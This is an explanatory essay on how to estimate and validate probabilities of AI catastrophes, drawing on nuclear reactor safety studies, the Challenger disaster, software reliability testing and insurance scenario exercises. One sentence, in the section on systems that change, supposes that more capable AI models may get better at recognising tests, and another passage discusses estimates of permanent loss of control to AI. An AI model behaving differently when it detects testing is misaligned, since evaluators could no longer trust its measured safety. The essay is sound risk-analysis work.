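Insurers can check a model of flood losses against decades of flood records. As Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report, nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes this way, because no such catastrophe has happened and the model is meant to help prevent one. Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, and the accidents since then provide a test of their estimates.

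### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) calculated the risk of a core meltdown at American commercial reactors, which had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. A team of 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, spent three years and about $4 million on the study, analysing thousands of accident paths with event trees and fault trees.

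Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. For 100 reactors, they estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that soon killed 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteor hitting an American city. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove they had included every important accident, but thought a serious omission unlikely.

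Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) gave the Commission a critical review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They considered the method sound. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that a factor of 5 understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, and the treatment of failures with a common cause was inadequate.

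The reviewers also wrote that no event tree can be mathematically complete, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Some had "a nagging uncertainty" that an important accident path would turn up, while others thought undiscovered paths could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error range was much too narrow. The Commission stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, according to a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International.

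In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. That is one event every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, a rate 4 to 10 times the 1975 estimate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more such events would have been only 1–4%.

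This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Chernobyl reactor had a different design from those in the study. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two would have been about 9–17%. The top of the study's range, one in 4,000, also fits the record reasonably well.

The estimates of cost were worse. The same 2012 paper finds that nuclear accidents costing over $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as this kind of analysis implied, because the calculated losses lacked the heavy tail of real losses. That comparison uses 99 events at many kinds of nuclear facility, so it doesn't test the 1975 study alone. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all other statistical studies also found large underestimates.

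The study was more successful at identifying which accidents to worry about. It listed small coolant leaks, routine disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error among the main contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was neglecting these contributors, and all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. The Commission now uses this kind of analysis widely, alongside engineering judgement.

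The ways an AI system could cause harm are harder to list than those of a nuclear power plant. Rasmussen's team could list every large source of radioactivity in a plant, and they knew that a large release required melted fuel, so they could work back from that one event. Harm from a general-purpose AI model does not depend on any single event, since the model could contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a financial crash.

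Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current estimates of AI risk are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help analysts choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. An estimate also stops being a lower bound if the analyst overestimates the risk from the scenarios it includes.

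### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that NASA's managers put the chance at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to one in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

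Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' rate and one in 4,000 at the managers' rate. Someone who had thought the managers' figure 100 times as likely to be right as the engineers' should have favoured the engineers' figure by about nine to one after the accident. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

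Twenty-five safe flights would have been much weaker evidence. Even if the engineers' higher estimate was right, a run of 25 safe flights had a 78% chance of happening, so it would hardly have counted against that estimate. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the yearly risk is far below 1%.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very low calculated probability is usually less trustworthy than it looks. The calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

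P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the probability of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

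A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. American weapons designers expected the 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

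Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, used about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

The analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when nobody would be alive to study the question on a planet that had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, noticed the flaw. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion a year. A flawed safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the system is dangerous.

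The main difficulty is that the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is usually little more than a guess. If it were one in a million in the example instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion. This reasoning is a good reason to reject the report's one in a billion as a final answer, but it doesn't establish that one in a million is right.

The problem is most serious for the smallest probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) for a collider disaster. The equally low estimate for a neural network with 20 rare features depends on the features being independent. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they share a single cause would raise that estimate to at least one in 100 million.

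A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Estimates in the middle of the range can move either way. Suppose a calculation gives a 5% risk and has a 20% chance of being flawed. The overall risk is then 4.2% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and 10% if it is 30%.

No argument is certain, so any risk estimate could be based on a flawed one. Adding a second argument that doesn't rely on the first reduces the chance of this error. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two estimates of AI risk that rely on the same benchmark scores would not be independent.

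### A billion hours without a failure

Some safety claims would take too long to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

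They also examined whether engineers could predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement as they fix bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't solve the problem either. The calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and showing that they do at such low failure rates would take just as much testing. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

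Testing time is less of an obstacle for many AI systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that makes one decision a month would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. A developer can also run many copies of a language model at once, and a million copies would complete 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. But the inputs would have to resemble real use, and someone would have to judge the outputs. Butler and Finelli note that judging outputs can take much longer than producing them.

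Bayesian methods can partly overcome the limit by combining test results with other evidence. Suppose that design reviews and mathematical proofs make engineers 90% confident that a program fails at most once in a billion hours, and they assume nothing about the other 10%. They then run the program for n hours without a failure. In the worst case, the other 10% is concentrated around a failure rate of 1/n per hour, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the program has a good chance of passing the test. The average failure rate is then about 0.04/n per hour, plus at most one in a billion.

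After a million hours without a failure, this estimate of the failure rate is about 4 in 100 million per hour, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. Demonstrating an average rate of 2 in a billion per hour would take about 40 million hours without a failure, instead of the more than a billion required by the rule of three.

The improvement depends on how confident the engineers are before the tests begin. If only 50% confidence was justified, rather than 90%, the average rate after a million hours is seven times as high. Engineers can review the design of conventional software line by line, but an AI model learns its behaviour in training, so they have much less basis for 90% confidence.

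### Systems that change

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

Suppose the bank's supplier replaces the AI model in the payment approver every three months, so each version handles about 2.5 million payments. Even if none of them goes seriously wrong, the 95% upper bound on that version's failure rate is 1.2 in a million, six times the approver's assumed rate of one in five million. The bank could combine the records of several versions, but only by assuming that they fail at similar rates.

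New tools can add failures that were impossible before. If the approver is allowed to edit customers' account details, a single mistake could send many later payments to the wrong person. Earlier tests and simulated years don't include that event, no matter how many were run.

Rasmussen's team warned readers in 1975 not to multiply their figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because the reactors would be different by then. They expected newer ones to be safer. AI models change in months instead of decades, and a more capable model may be safer in some ways, more dangerous in others, and better at recognising tests.

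People adapt as well. Suppose an attack on the bank has a 0.1% chance of success and the criminals try 300 times. If the chance stays the same, they have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. If they learn enough from each failure to raise their chance by 1% of its current value, the chance on the last try is still only about 2%, but they have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk models describe one typical attack against fixed defences and leave out the reactions of attackers and defenders. Modellers could add these reactions, but each one requires additional uncertain inputs. They could also use agent-based modelling, which simulates many individuals who respond to each other. The simplest option is to keep the model static and update it often. Workshop participants generally thought that important events, such as the release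 of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, but they doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

Estimating how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime also requires a baseline, which is what criminals would do without AI. Recent records will stop providing that baseline as more criminals use AI in ways that investigators can't see.

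### Validation without disasters

Workshop participants proposed several partial checks. Besides ordinary sensitivity analysis, an analyst can test whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model that fails these checks is clearly unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong because changing the numbers doesn't reveal scenarios the model left out.

Experiments can test individual steps in the chain. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. This is probably the most useful check available now, although it can't show how many more criminals will launch attacks.

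Ord and colleagues suggest testing models against smaller disasters. If a model predicts both large and small losses, the small ones will soon show whether it is roughly right about common events. But a model that passes this test may still be wrong about large losses. In the nuclear industry, estimates of how often reactor cores melt were much better than estimates of how often accidents cost over $1 billion.

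The workshop recommends using several models, but combining them is harder for AI risk than for weather, where forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best. AI risk models have no track record, so any weights would mostly reflect the analyst's opinion. Agreement between models is still somewhat reassuring if different people built them from different evidence.

Outside scrutiny matters more when there is no track record to check the estimates against. Lewis and colleagues found that the *Reactor Safety Study* was so hard to follow that its lack of clarity impaired proper review. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of every assumption with the evidence for it, and say that an organisation that helps build a model shouldn't also audit it.

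### Should governments use existential-risk probabilities?

The most disputed estimates concern human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

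Neither past cases nor theory can justify a probability of losing control of superintelligent AI to a sceptic, because nothing similar has happened and no established theory covers AI and society. An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons as different as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and neither is evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they know the laws of motion, but AI forecasters have no comparable laws to use.

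That leaves personal judgement, which people may mistake for the result of a tested method when it is expressed as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy. For example, a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who could reasonably reject the estimate behind the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a project that surveys experts about AI.

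*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that policymakers often have nothing better than rough expert judgement. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough. An explicit number at least lets others see the assumptions behind a decision and where they disagree.

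Supporters of forecasting add that forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. Scoring works well when many questions are resolved quickly, but badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, an observer who initially thought both equally likely to be right would favour the second by only 52% to 48%.

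The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes one attempt to get more forecasts and update them faster. The institute asks four leading language models for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. In September 2026 the median forecasts were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier put the risk by 2050 at 2%.

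The institute supports the use of language models with evidence that one had matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark by July 2026. This is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but weak evidence that the models can predict catastrophes decades away, because a benchmark can score only questions that already have answers. The forecasts also imply that the yearly risk between late 2027 and 2030 will be more than ten times as high as in the first year, so a good record in the first year would reveal little about the later period, which matters more.

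The language models may also have learned from the same human arguments. If so, agreement among them adds little.

Whether these numbers are good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk by 2050, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth $100 trillion. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, and the experts' figure and all four models' forecasts are well above that. If it costs $500 billion, the break-even probability is 5%, so the measure is worthwhile at the language models' 6% but not at the experts' 2%.

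Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in the second case. It is weaker in the first but still applies, because several estimates above 0.1% don't prove that the risk is above 0.1% if none of them has a sound basis. But a government that rejects the cheap measure is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and it has no better evidence for that assumption.

### Choosing without a single probability

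Robust decision making is a method for finding an option that works acceptably under many assumptions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it for long-term problems such as water planning. The analyst simulates each option under many combinations of inputs without assigning them probabilities, identifies the conditions in which the option does badly, and looks for ways to improve it.

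Regret is a common measure of the difference between an option's result and the best result available under the same conditions. The bank can use it to compare clerks, limited automation and full automation. Full automation saves $5 million a year, and limited automation saves $4 million with a tenth of the disaster risk. The table gives each option's regret in expected yearly gain.

| Yearly probability of the $1 billion disaster under full automation | Clerks | Limited automation | Full automation |
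|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $4.9 million | $0.9 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | $4.0 million | $0.1 million | 0 |
| 1% | $3.0 million | 0 | $8.0 million |
| 5% | 0 | $1.0 million | $45 million |

Limited automation is never more than $1 million a year worse than the best option, while full automation can be $45 million worse. The bank can compare them this way without deciding which row is most likely. Limited automation is also the best choice whenever the probability is between about 0.11% and 4%, and it is easier to judge whether the probability falls in that range than to estimate it exactly.

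The result still depends on judgements about probability, because the bank must choose which rows to include. If it added a row for 10%, the regret of limited automation would rise to $6 million, and the clerks would have the smallest maximum regret. The bank must consider that row too unlikely to matter if it leaves it out. The method also shares the problem of missing scenarios, since an option can look robust merely because nobody simulated the conditions in which it fails.

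### Pricing a fixed disaster

Another approach is to specify a disaster in detail and estimate only the loss. The US Treasury does this for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI.

The Treasury publishes one scenario a year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer estimates its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much of the total the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of the relevant firms respond. The programme costs between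 $4 million and $7 million a year.

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the exercise fixes the scenario and estimates the damage, but leaves out the probability, which is the hardest part of the problem. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that the chief insurance regulator of Washington, DC, rejected terrorism models as inherently unreliable because they had too little data about human behaviour. That objection applies mainly to predictions of whether and where terrorists will attack, because an insurer can estimate the cost of a destroyed building without knowing why someone destroyed it.

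A fixed scenario can also reveal losses that happen together. Suppose a regulator asked 1,000 banks to assume that the payment approver they all use had released every fraudulent payment for six hours on the same Monday. Each bank could estimate its loss from its own records, and the regulator could add up the losses without needing a copula or a probability that the banks fail together. The regulator could then check whether the banks and their insurers had enough capital to cover the total.

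Without a probability, however, the exercise can't show how much to spend on prevention. A $50 billion loss might justify a large effort if it were expected once in 100 years, but almost none if it were expected once in a billion years. The estimates also depend on the details of the scenario. If the cloud service took a month to return instead of a week, the losses could be much higher. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, which a scenario with one location and a fixed end would miss.

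An earlier proposal, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), does include probabilities. One group would invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, so that the people who invent a frightening story do not also decide how probable it is. The underwriters would still have no record of similar events, so their probabilities would face the same objections as any other expert judgement.

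The proposal divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Repeating the exercise moves catastrophes from the third group to the second, where people can at least estimate the loss and prepare, but it gives no way to count how many remain in the third.
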